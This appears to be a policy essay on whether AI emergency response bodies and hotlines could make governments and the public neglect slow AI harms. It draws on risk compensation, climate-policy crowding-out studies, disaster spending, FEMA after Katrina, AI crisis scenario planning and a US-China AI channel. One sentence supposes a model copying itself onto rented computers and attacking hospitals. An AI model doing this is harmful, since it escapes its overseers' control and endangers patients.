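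New Orleans is the standard example. Raymond Burby, in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006), recounts how Congress approved stronger flood defences after a hurricane in 1965. The Army Corps of Engineers expected only 21% of the benefits to come from protecting existing buildings and 79% from new development that the levees would make possible. Katrina flooded much of that development in 2005.

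In New Orleans, officials planned the extra exposure and counted it as a benefit. It is harder to say how much this exposure offset the levees' protection, because the city would have grown somewhat anyway and the better levees did keep out lesser storms. Rules could have restrained the building boom. Burby also found that households claimed less for flood damage in states that made local governments plan for natural hazards.

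Deposit insurance guarantees people's savings if their bank fails, which prevents panics because savers no longer need to rush to withdraw their money. But they also have less reason to care what the bank does with it, and the bank can make riskier loans knowing that the insurer will cover part of the loss. In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002), Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, especially where the government had deregulated interest rates and legal institutions were weak. Countries with shaky banks may also be more likely to insure deposits. The two economists tried to account for this, but a comparison of countries can't fully rule it out as an explanation.

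Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* that generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis and with safer ones during it. Anyone evaluating the insurance in 2006 would have seen the higher risk but missed most of the benefits. An AI response body evaluated before its first crisis could be misjudged in the same way.

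### Why the findings differ

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund, an American traffic safety specialist, tried to explain the conflicting results. He argued that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so.

| Measure | Do people notice it? | Does it affect them? | Do they have a motive to take more risk? | Are they free to? | Offset |
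|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams in car doors | Rarely | Only in a crash | Weak | Yes | Close to none |
| Seat belts | Yes | Mostly in a crash | Some: a quicker journey | Partly; speed limits apply | Small, if any |
| Levees | Yes | Yes, the land stays dry | Strong: cheap land to build on | Yes, unless planners object | Large in places, though hard to measure |
| Deposit insurance | Banks do | Yes, savers stay put | Strong: higher profits | Depends on supervision | More crises where institutions are weak |

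Hedlund's conditions are more useful for ruling out risk compensation than for predicting it. Cyclists notice their helmets, may feel safer in them, often enjoy speed and are free to pedal harder, yet most studies found little or no compensation. The conditions also leave out who bears the losses. Reckless drivers risk their own lives, but the motive to take risks is much stronger under moral hazard, when some or all of the losses fall on others. A property developer can sell the houses and be gone before the flood, and a bank's shareholders keep the profits from a risky loan while the insurer shares the losses.

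### What AI developers and governments might do

Ordinary citizens meet few of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. Even those who have heard of an AI response body make few decisions about AI in which they would benefit from being less careful. A hotline to Beijing, for example, probably wouldn't lead them to give a chatbot more work.

Developers are different because they know about the institutions, gain from releasing models early, and have considerable freedom under laws like California's over how much to test. Whether an institution affects them depends on its type. A company that must report an accident still suffers the losses from it and gets bad publicity as well, so a notification rule may give it a reason to test more, or to avoid reporting. A body that contains failures reduces those losses, so it may give the company less reason to test.

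Suppose, hypothetically, that a serious failure does $1 billion of damage and the developer has to pay $600 million of that. A $5 million test that cuts the chance of failure from 3% to 2% saves the developer an expected $6 million, so the developer runs it. If a response body can halve the damage, the test saves the developer only an expected $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it.

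The public is still better off with the response body. Expected damage was $20 million before the body existed (2% of $1 billion). It would have fallen to $10 million if the developer had kept testing, but without the test it falls only to $15 million, an offset of 0.5. Now suppose the test had cost $12 million and cut the chance of failure from 5% to 2%. The developer would again run the test before the body existed and skip it afterwards, but expected damage would rise to $25 million, an offset of 1.5.

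There is no direct evidence that any AI developer has behaved this way. The argument is an inference from banks and levees, and so far it is rather weak, because few existing bodies could halve the damage from any incident. It will become stronger if governments create teams that can restore services quickly, or promise to pay for damage that a developer would otherwise cover. Making developers pay the full cost of failures, including the cost of the response, would weaken the motive to take risks, just as supervision can restrain an insured bank.

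A government might also take more risk if it expected a response body to contain failures, though this too is an inference. It could connect more hospitals, benefit offices or power stations to AI systems, or be less strict with developers. The government would know about the body, having set it up, and would have both the motive and the freedom to rely on it.

One step in the complacency claim is that people relax, and all of this bears only on whether they relax by taking more risks. Testing a model less carefully makes an accident more likely, but it is little evidence of whether people have stopped paying attention to slow harms or whether they would support a policy against them. The experiments on climate "moral hazard" measure that support.

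Levees suggest one way that protection against sudden harm could contribute to gradual harm, even if people remain as attentive as before. New Orleans expanded behind its levees over forty years, one subdivision at a time, and each new house was a reasonable purchase if the levees held. A ministry that trusts a response team to handle AI outages could similarly let its manual procedures lapse, office by office. A counterpart to the planning rules Burby favoured would require each office to show, before it switches to an AI system, that it could still do the work without one.

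## Whether one measure reduces public support for another

A ministry takes more risk when it lets its manual procedures lapse. Voters can react to an emergency body in another way, by withdrawing their support for other policies. Climate researchers have studied this reaction more closely than anyone else, because they fear that cheap or partial measures will weaken support for cutting emissions. Climate change builds up over decades, as slow AI harms would, but scientists can measure it far better.

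One measure crowds out support for another when people back the second less because the first exists or is on offer. For example, residents of a town that often floods might vote against a flood wall because the town hands out free sandbags and they think those are enough.

Two other effects can be mistaken for this one. The first is the "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one danger leaves less for others. For example, residents might lose interest in the wall because the town's main employer is about to close. The second is "single action bias", the habit of stopping after one protective step even when more would help, as when a resident stacks sandbags at the door but never buys insurance. Both ideas owe much to the psychologist Elke Weber, who described single action bias in 1997.

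The difference matters because a finite pool of worry would count against the complacency claim. If people can worry only so much in total, a hotline that made them less worried about sudden AI accidents would leave them more able to worry about slow harms. The critics' argument works only if worry about both kinds of harm falls together.

### Worry during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) studied whether the COVID-19 pandemic reduced concern about climate change. They tracked people's worries and attention in the United States, Italy and China, along with news coverage and Twitter posts. As worry about the virus rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a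 finite pool of worry.

An early presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was visibly worsening, rose too.

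Other surveys found mostly similar results. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that their concern about climate change had fallen. The residents rated it a bigger threat than the virus. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compares surveys from January 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the following autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 EU countries. Europe had also just had an extremely hot summer, which may explain the rise, but the surveys do show that the war didn't stop people from worrying about the climate.

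Ukrainians are a harder test of whether one worry reduces another, because the war is in their own country. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. People who said the war had changed their lives completely had about 2.4 times the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with those it had affected least. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the worry. Anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

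Some evidence, however, suggests that concern about one problem can fall when another becomes more pressing. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite studies in which concern about the climate fell during recessions in Britain and the United States. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) examines nearly 24 million posts and finds that people who tweeted about the climate expressed less fear when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Tweets record what people choose to say in public, and the people who kept posting about the climate during the pandemic may have differed from those who stopped.

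A policy can lose support when people's attention shifts, even if they remain worried about the problem. In a survey experiment with more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries, a short reminder of the climate crisis raised support for fuel taxes by 12 percentage points. When the researchers also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression, most of that gain disappeared. This experiment tested distraction by another danger, so evidence on whether a remedy can have the same effect has to come from experiments that offer people a remedy.

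### A green energy default and a carbon tax

Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities ran the most direct tests, six experiments published in 2019. They asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forcing them. Under the nudge, electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan by default, and anyone could opt out. The tax would cut emissions far more, but it would also raise prices.

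In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined that they were policymakers. Some could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them passed it. Others could pass the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% of them passed the tax, even though they could have passed it along with the default.

The effect was weaker when the team tried again with 800 people. When the default was available, support for the tax fell from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% among people who had read a description stressing the tax's cost. Neither fall was statistically significant by itself. Across all the climate experiments, however, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, modest but clearly different from zero.

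The later experiments tested other explanations, such as that people dislike passing two policies at once. The researchers offered some of 802 participants an unrelated default, which would enrol employees in a pension plan. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% whether or not the pension default was available. When the green energy default was available, support for the tax fell from 45% to 26%.

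Single action bias didn't explain the results either. If people wanted to take one step and stop, deciding on the tax first should have reduced support for the default as much as the reverse. In an experiment with 1,208 people, 61% supported the carbon tax when asked about it first, and 43% when they had already decided on the default. Support for the default, the cheaper policy, was about 86% in either order. A similar pattern appeared with pensions, where a savings default reduced support for expanding social security from 59% to 41%.

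Expertise did little to prevent this effect. The team also surveyed 641 graduates of a school of public policy, more than half of whom had some policy experience. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% supported the tax, compared with 59% of those who considered the default first. On average, the graduates rated the default as slightly more effective than the tax, though the tax is in fact much more effective.

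In the last experiment, the researchers told some people that the default would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. Among people who saw the default first, support for the tax was 60% without this information and 72% with it, about the same as the 70% among people who considered the tax first. Telling people that the revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well, with 73% in favour. Describing the default honestly barely reduced support for it, from 82% to 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

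This result is encouraging, but it rests on a single experiment of about 750 people, in which the crowding out was weaker than in the earlier experiments and only borderline significant. Ignorance also doesn't fully explain the effect, because in the earlier experiments even people who knew that the tax would do more were less willing to pass it once the default was available. The researchers suspect wishful thinking, in which people use a painless option as an excuse to avoid a painful one and find the excuse harder to keep up when the facts are in front of them.

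Lower support does harm only if it changes what a government does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a default would cut emissions by 1 unit and a tax by 20, and that the tax has a 30% chance of becoming law. If the default lowers that chance to 20%, the expected loss is 2 units, twice what the default saves. If it lowers the chance to 27%, the loss is 0.6 units and the default is still worth having. The default breaks even if it lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. The experiments show that individuals' support can fall by much more than 5 points, but they don't show how much this lowers the chance of a law passing.

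### Households that had already done something

Seth Werfel, a political scientist at Stanford, studied people's reactions to measures they had already taken, whereas the default was only a proposal. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident, Japan had a national campaign to save electricity, called *setsuden*. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan and gave half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving steps they had taken. Of the rest, some read only a description of the campaign and others read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

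Stanford News (2017) reported that people who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, whatever their political ideology. They were also more likely to think that individual action mattered more than government action. The published paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), attributes the effect to a sense that there has been enough progress, and finds larger effects among people who had done more.

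Critics of AI institutions fear that sense of progress. But the checklist may also have made people feel that they had done their share and that someone else should pay now. That feeling would also be stronger among people who had done more, so the pattern fits either explanation. The difference matters for AI because a hotline can make citizens feel that progress has been made without making them feel they have sacrificed anything.

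A survey in New Zealand found nearly the same result as Werfel's. In Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, some of the 1,846 owners of small rural properties surveyed read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, and the rest did not. Those who read it were less supportive of climate policy, and the effect was weaker for biodiversity policy. As with the pension default, the effect was larger when both measures dealt with the same problem.

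However, *Moderating spillover*, a 2021 paper, finds that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. It reduced support only when people read that individuals, rather than industry, would bear the policy's cost. People can easily see a carbon tax as a cost to individuals, so the Japanese result may apply more to taxes than to climate policy in general.

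### Adapting to climate change

Climate adaptation is a closer parallel to emergency bodies. It includes measures, such as sea walls and drought-resistant farming, that reduce the damage from climate change without slowing it. For years, some environmentalists were reluctant to discuss adaptation because they worried it might make people think the problem was manageable.

A pair of experiments published in 2015 tested whether reading about adaptation lowers concern about climate change. In the first, people read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to use water efficiently, to reduce emissions or to cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the other versions, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The article had apparently reminded them of the risk. The second experiment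 did not reproduce this result, so it is weak evidence that reading about adaptation raises concern. Neither experiment found any sign that it lowers concern.

In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) had 2,000 participants read versions of a short newspaper-style article on a proposal to raise the gasoline tax, as they explain in The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*. Information about the cost of adaptation slightly raised support for the tax. The emphasis on cost may explain this, because an article about Miami spending hundreds of millions of dollars to lift its streets above the water doesn't suggest that the sea is under control.

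### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is the case that worries climate campaigners most. One method would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This could lower temperatures fairly quickly but would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, much as a response team might contain an AI accident without affecting the slower harms.

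Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested the idea by giving each of 658 German adults €10, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection, including its risks. Another read extra material on future warming, to separate the effect of learning about aerosol injection from that of reading a longer text.

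People who had read about the particles bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 for those who had read only the basic text and 4.22 for those who had read the extra material on warming. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as education and a feeling of moral duty, people who had read about the particles bought about 0.8 more offsets than those who had read only the basic text, a statistically significant difference.

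The evidence for that increase is weaker than the evidence that support did not fall. The researchers asked about moral duty and several other characteristics after people had read the texts, so the texts could have changed the answers, and adjusting for such answers can bias the result. They also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who completed the experiment, mostly for finishing too fast to have read carefully.

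The reason for the increase is uncertain too. Of those who read about the particles, 42% said it made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said less. But people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets. Merk et al. think people saw the particles as a threat and wanted to make their use less likely. That would explain why opponents of research on the method bought more, but people with no objection to the research did too.

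More recent experiments have mostly found no effect in either direction. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) argued that earlier results conflicted partly because of the experiments' design. Participants who can tell that a study is about the climate may behave differently, and many studies measured only opinions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo therefore gave 2,284 Americans three texts on unrelated subjects, such as abortion and gene editing, and varied only one, which covered geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants could then donate money they had just earned and click on links to real petitions.

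In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, against 14.3% of those who read about cutting emissions and 14.8% of those who read about racism. Rates of clicking on the climate petition were just as close. Average support for a carbon tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group, at 3.71 on a five-point scale against 3.80 and 3.81 in the other two groups, but the difference wasn't significant. The data rule out an effect on tax support larger than about 0.2 points, roughly half the average effect of the green energy default, but a small amount of crowding out could still exist.

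Two other experiments had similar results using different methods. Merk and Wagner reached about 340,000 people on Facebook and found that mentioning geoengineering or carbon removal usually made no difference to their support for a large environmental organisation. The exceptions involved extreme messages. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,509 Americans, some of whom had read a balanced account of the particles. The account did not change average support for cutting emissions, but it made readers less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations) and more inclined to think that delay would force the world to rely on harmful, unproven technologies (by 0.20).

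### Why the results point both ways

The green energy default repeatedly reduced support for a tax in experiments, while geoengineering mostly did not. The table compares the measures on two features that could explain the difference.

| What people heard about | Does it seem to solve the same problem? | Does it make the danger seem worse? | Support for cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green energy default | Yes | Probably not | Fell by 8 to 19 points |
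| The same default, with its small effect stated | Only a little of it | Probably not | No fall |
| Pension default | No | No | No change |
| Own energy saving, in Japan | Yes | Probably not | Fell by about 13% |
| Irrigation against drought | No, only its effects | Perhaps | Rose among moderates once, otherwise no change |
| Geoengineering, with its risks | Partly | Yes | No change, or a small rise |
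| Geoengineering, as nearly enough | Yes | Less so | Fell |

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a 2019 experiment in which Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering lowered support for emissions cuts. The size of the drop depended on how geoengineering was described, and it was clearest when the text suggested that people would hardly need to do anything else. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues asked whether descriptions could also explain the mixed results on carbon removal, and they found no crowding out when they compared people who had all read about climate change.

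The cost of the competing policy is a third influence. Most of the clear falls in support were for a tax that people expected to pay, and the default stopped reducing that support when people heard that other taxes could be cut. If people don't mind the larger policy, they don't need a smaller one as an excuse to reject it. Cost can't be the full explanation, though, since geoengineering left support for a carbon tax almost unchanged.

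Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, used such findings to advise officials who promote a small measure to state accurately how much it will achieve and to present it as a step towards a larger goal. The default experiments directly support only the advice about accuracy.

### What carries over to an AI hotline

An AI hotline resembles the green energy default in that it costs the public almost nothing, sounds sensible, and lets people believe that somebody has acted. It also resembles geoengineering, because a government that sets up an emergency line is admitting that there may be an emergency. Whether the hotline reduces support for other measures probably depends on how the government announces it. Saying "We now have AI risk under control" would make a drop in support more likely. People would have much less reason to relax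 if they were told "This line is for sudden incidents, and it will do nothing about jobs or about our growing dependence on AI."

Adding a sentence of that kind would take little effort, and in the default experiment, being honest about the smaller measure's limits reduced support for it little or not at all. But few ministers want to launch something by listing what it can't do, so governments still have reason to leave the sentence out. Washington and Beijing couldn't write one yet because they haven't defined what counts as an incident.

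The pension result is harder to apply. It suggests that a measure reduces support only for other policies on what people regard as the same problem. A hotline should therefore not reduce support for policies on jobs if people see job losses as an economic problem and rogue models as a security problem, but it might if they see both as part of a single problem called "AI risk". None of the climate experiments shows which view of AI is more common.

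Policies against slow AI harms may also burden the public less than a carbon tax. A rule requiring offices to keep enough trained staff to work without AI would cost employers first, and *Moderating spillover* suggests that crowding out is unlikely when industry pays. But if voters expected the rule to slow services or raise prices, they might start to see the hotline as a convenient substitute.

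If a hotline alarmed people instead of reassuring them, the COVID-19 research suggests that their worry about AI accidents would probably not reduce their worry about slow harms, and might even increase it. Attention expands less easily than worry, so people could stay just as concerned about dependence on AI while hearing and talking about it less. The pandemic studies mainly followed a worry that was growing, so they provide little evidence about whether concerns also fall together, or whether calm about accidents would at least free attention for slower problems, as critics sometimes hope.

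All these comparisons depend on people hearing the message. In the Chicago experiment, about 70% of those who had read about the particles later recognised the method as one that some experts consider promising, compared with about 20% of the rest. Few government announcements reach so many people so clearly. Most of the experiments also recorded opinions within minutes of people reading a single text. Even Werfel, who asked about steps people had taken years earlier, reminded them of those steps just before asking about the tax. The effect of a real hotline could fade within days, or grow as officials mention the hotline whenever someone asks what they are doing about AI.

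Officials may also overestimate how easily the public relaxes. In a climate disaster game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as citizens didn't cut back their efforts when geoengineering was available, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Officials who make the same mistake about AI could delay a useful response body, or say little about it, to prevent a public reaction that wouldn't have happened.

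## What emergency bodies do to attention and money inside governments

An AI emergency body could lead officials to neglect slow harms, even if no voter ever heard of it, because it needs staff, meetings and money that they could otherwise devote to those harms. This could happen without anyone feeling reassured, since an official may worry a great deal about dependence on AI and still spend the whole week on incident reports.

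### Why governments attend to events

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why government attention moves in jumps. A president or a legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most policy to specialists in agencies and committees, who make only small changes to it from year to year. When an accident, a scandal or a new way of describing the problem draws the leaders' attention to a subject, policy may change more in a few months than in the previous decade.

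These bursts of attention often leave behind new agencies that keep working after leaders have turned to something else. An AI emergency body would keep some officials working on AI once the headlines stop. But a body founded after a cyberattack will probably hire people who know about cyberattacks, and they may go on seeing AI as a security problem for years.

Deadlines also favour events over slower problems. Suppose a law requires an AI office to review every incident report, companies send 100 reports a year, and each review takes ten working days. If the office has six analysts who each work 220 days a year, the reviews take up 1,000 of their 1,320 days and leave 320 for slower problems. If the office would have had six analysts anyway, the law has taken away most of the time they could have spent on those problems. But if the legislature would otherwise have paid for only one analyst,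 who would have had 220 days for them, the law has added 100 days. Sahoo's model of policy myopia leaves out the second case because it has no term for hiring.

### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Elections give politicians another reason to wait for disasters instead of preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county and allowed for national swings. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in that county. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning, brought no detectable gain.

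Yet preparedness was a good investment. Increasing preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by an estimated 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7 within one cycle, and about $15 in total if the benefits shrink by 6% a year and money earns 4% interest. The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

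Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a plausible range of about $1.60 to $13 for the $7 figure. That figure is also an average, and if governments pay for the most urgent projects first, additional dollars will save less than earlier ones.

Voters may not be as shortsighted as the paper's title suggests. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to people, such as farmers who had lost crops, not when it paid for shared needs like clearing debris, so they may simply like receiving money. The 2035 Initiative, a climate research group, reports in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators tend to think. If so, politicians neglect preparation partly because they underestimate how much voters care about it.

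An AI response body is a form of preparation, so politicians who don't expect preparation to win them votes will tend to underfund it, along with any work on slow harms. Both may lose funding to compensation after a disaster, rather than to each other as critics suppose.

Healy and Malhotra also found no measurable reduction in damage from money meant to improve emergency response, such as training for first responders. The savings came from other kinds of preparedness. They counted only damage to property and crops, so they would have missed any lives that trained crews saved. Still, if AI is similar, a government may prevent more damage by making its systems harder to break than by hiring people to respond when they break.

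### FEMA and the fifteen scenarios

Governments can reorganize work on familiar dangers when a new one becomes urgent. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates American disaster aid, became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of FEMA's functions went to the department's directorate for preparedness and response, according to the Heritage Foundation, while an office responsible for terrorism training went to the directorate for borders and transport.

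Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed planning at the new Department of Homeland Security in July 2005, seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes how officials used 15 disaster scenarios to draw up a list of tasks, then used the tasks to identify 36 capabilities that police, fire and medical services should have. Twelve of the scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the other three were a major earthquake, a pandemic and a major hurricane.

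None of the scenarios was an ordinary flood, the country's most frequent natural disaster. The White House council that wrote them left out events for which it believed the country already had well-tested responses. Department officials told GAO they were less concerned about planning for natural disasters because they had so much experience and data.

That reasoning resembles the complacency claim, in that officials gave a danger less attention because they thought existing arrangements covered it. But their confidence came from decades of dealing with floods and storms, not from creating a new office. The danger they set aside was also sudden, so the case doesn't show that emergency planning displaces work on slow harm.

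Grant funding reflected the same priorities. In the 2005 fiscal year, Congress gave the department about $2.4 billion for three grant programmes focused on terrorism and about $960 million for programmes covering all hazards. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown from $130 million to almost $2 billion in four years. When GAO asked local emergency services whether the department's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, 31 of the 39 that answered said they did not. GAO had not chosen the services at random, so their answers may not be representative of the whole country.

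It is less clear whether preparation for natural disasters shrank. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending on it fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, which they attribute to the new focus on terrorism. But their figures exclude a large grant programme for fire departments. With those grants included, spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Most of the fire grants were meant for terrorism, but a fire engine bought for a chemical attack can also be used in a flood.

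GAO likewise found that 30 of the 36 capabilities, including search and rescue, would be useful in any kind of disaster, and that grants for all hazards had also grown, though more slowly. Local officials used this overlap, and many preferred equipment they could use every week, partly to keep it from "rotting on the shelf", as one put it.

### What went wrong in Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Within weeks, Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the poor response might have been predicted from what local services had told GAO about the focus on terrorism.

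Later reviews make that explanation look incomplete. After the storm, GAO called for better capabilities in six areas: knowing what was happening, emergency communications, evacuation, search and rescue, logistics, and shelter for survivors. A city would need nearly all of these after a large terrorist attack. If four years of counterterrorism grants had prepared the country well for terrorism, they should have helped in New Orleans too. The failures there suggest that the country was poorly prepared for catastrophes of any kind.

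GAO also told the department to test and practise who was in charge of what, since more money for hurricanes would not have fixed unclear roles. In *Catastrophic Disasters* (2006), it proposed better leadership and financial controls alongside stronger capabilities. The storm's size also mattered, as it "almost immediately overwhelmed" state and local services, according to GAO findings quoted in American City & County's *GAO Report Details Changes Needed to Improve DHS Disaster Response*.

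Hurricane Rita hit Texas and Louisiana less than four weeks later. The Hudson Institute (2006) noted that the national response to Rita seemed more effective, and that states had fared differently in other recent disasters. FEMA belonged to the same department and had the same planning scenarios in both storms, so the focus on terrorism can't explain the difference. But the comparison is rough, because Rita was a different storm and officials had just seen what happened when they responded slowly.

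A shocking event can reshape a government's plans and grants within four years, and the change can last. The evidence that this change made the response to Katrina worse is much weaker. Attention shifted away from floods because of the September 11 attacks, not because the new Department of Homeland Security reassured people.

### How planners choose AI scenarios

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the 12 terrorism scenarios as a warning to AI crisis planners. A list of disasters determines which capabilities planners think of, and the American list kept shaping plans long after the threats had changed.

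Their alternative assumes that nobody can say which AI disaster is most likely. Planners write scenarios that differ as much as possible, for instance in whether someone intends the harm and whether a human approves the decisive action. For each scenario, they ask whether a given capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how much it would help and how much harm it would do. A government can use the scores to find capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. In a pilot, these were mostly ways of coordinating people, such as deciding in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis.

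The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Where possible, Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios with "rather clear trigger events or tangible harms", because these make it easier to say when a crisis starts and where a government can intervene. They cite *Gradual Disempowerment* here, so they evidently know about slow harm, but their method needs a moment at which to act.

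This is because the method requires a planner rating a capability to look for the earliest point in the scenario when a need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still work. If companies gradually stopped hiring junior accountants and officials lost the ability to work without AI, the government might agree to act only once it was too late. The planner would then have nothing to rate, although the harm could be enormous.

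The pilot did include one scenario of this kind, called "Winning the AGI Race", in the class on concentration of power. None of the rated capabilities proved indispensable for it. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that either their list of capabilities has a gap or the problem isn't one for emergency response. A government that got this result could pass the problem to another office, provided one was working on it.

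The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings for each, and its results are illustrative. The researchers worked for an independent taskforce, not a government. Their paper shows how careful planners can end up planning mostly for acute harms without feeling complacent, but not that they took anyone away from work on slow harms.

### Britain's risk register

In Britain, the view of AI as a slow-building risk has displaced the view of it as a potential emergency. The government's national risk register ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. The assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the register treats AI as a chronic driver, a lasting condition that makes other risks worse, rather than a possible cause of sudden disaster.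 It would have no separate entry for a model that copied itself onto rented computers and began attacking hospitals.

Ministers have one other way to prepare for such an event, the National Capabilities Assessment, which checks 23 of the government's response capabilities whatever the cause of the emergency. But no department is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require of those capabilities.

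This counts against the complacency claim, because critics expect governments to notice sudden AI harms and overlook slow ones, whereas the register covers slow harms and misses sudden ones. It doesn't show that Britain is dealing well with slow harms. A government can call a problem chronic and then do nothing about it, since a chronic problem seldom has to be solved this year. Britain also has an institute that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, so the gap on sudden harms is in the register, not in the government's whole approach to AI.

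Even ranking a risk first does not guarantee that a government will prepare well for it. Pandemic influenza was Britain's highest-ranked risk from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not plan for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, such as the one that causes Covid.

### Did the US-China channel replace rules?

Leaders could also deliberately use an emergency body as an excuse to avoid regulation. If the United States had used its incident channel with China this way, American officials would probably have become less willing to accept rules once they had the channel, or would have cited the channel when refusing them.

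But the Trump administration had already rejected international rules seven months before the agreement. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

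Trump made his remarks that week after Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the channel on 20 September but before the agreement. His opposition to guardrails predated both. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described it as "long-standing" on the day of the summit.

Little changed afterwards. Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He would have had less reason to give that warning if he had thought of the channel as a safe replacement for rules. He seems to have thought that talks with China might lead to rules. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to a syndicated report on ChinaTechNews.com, and he opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen in November, as EconoTimes reported. His stated reason was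 competition, not that the channel had made rules unnecessary.

Other officials kept asking for more. Bessent said in November that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. Later that month, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. The channel evidently hadn't prevented further agreements, although these too concerned acute dangers.

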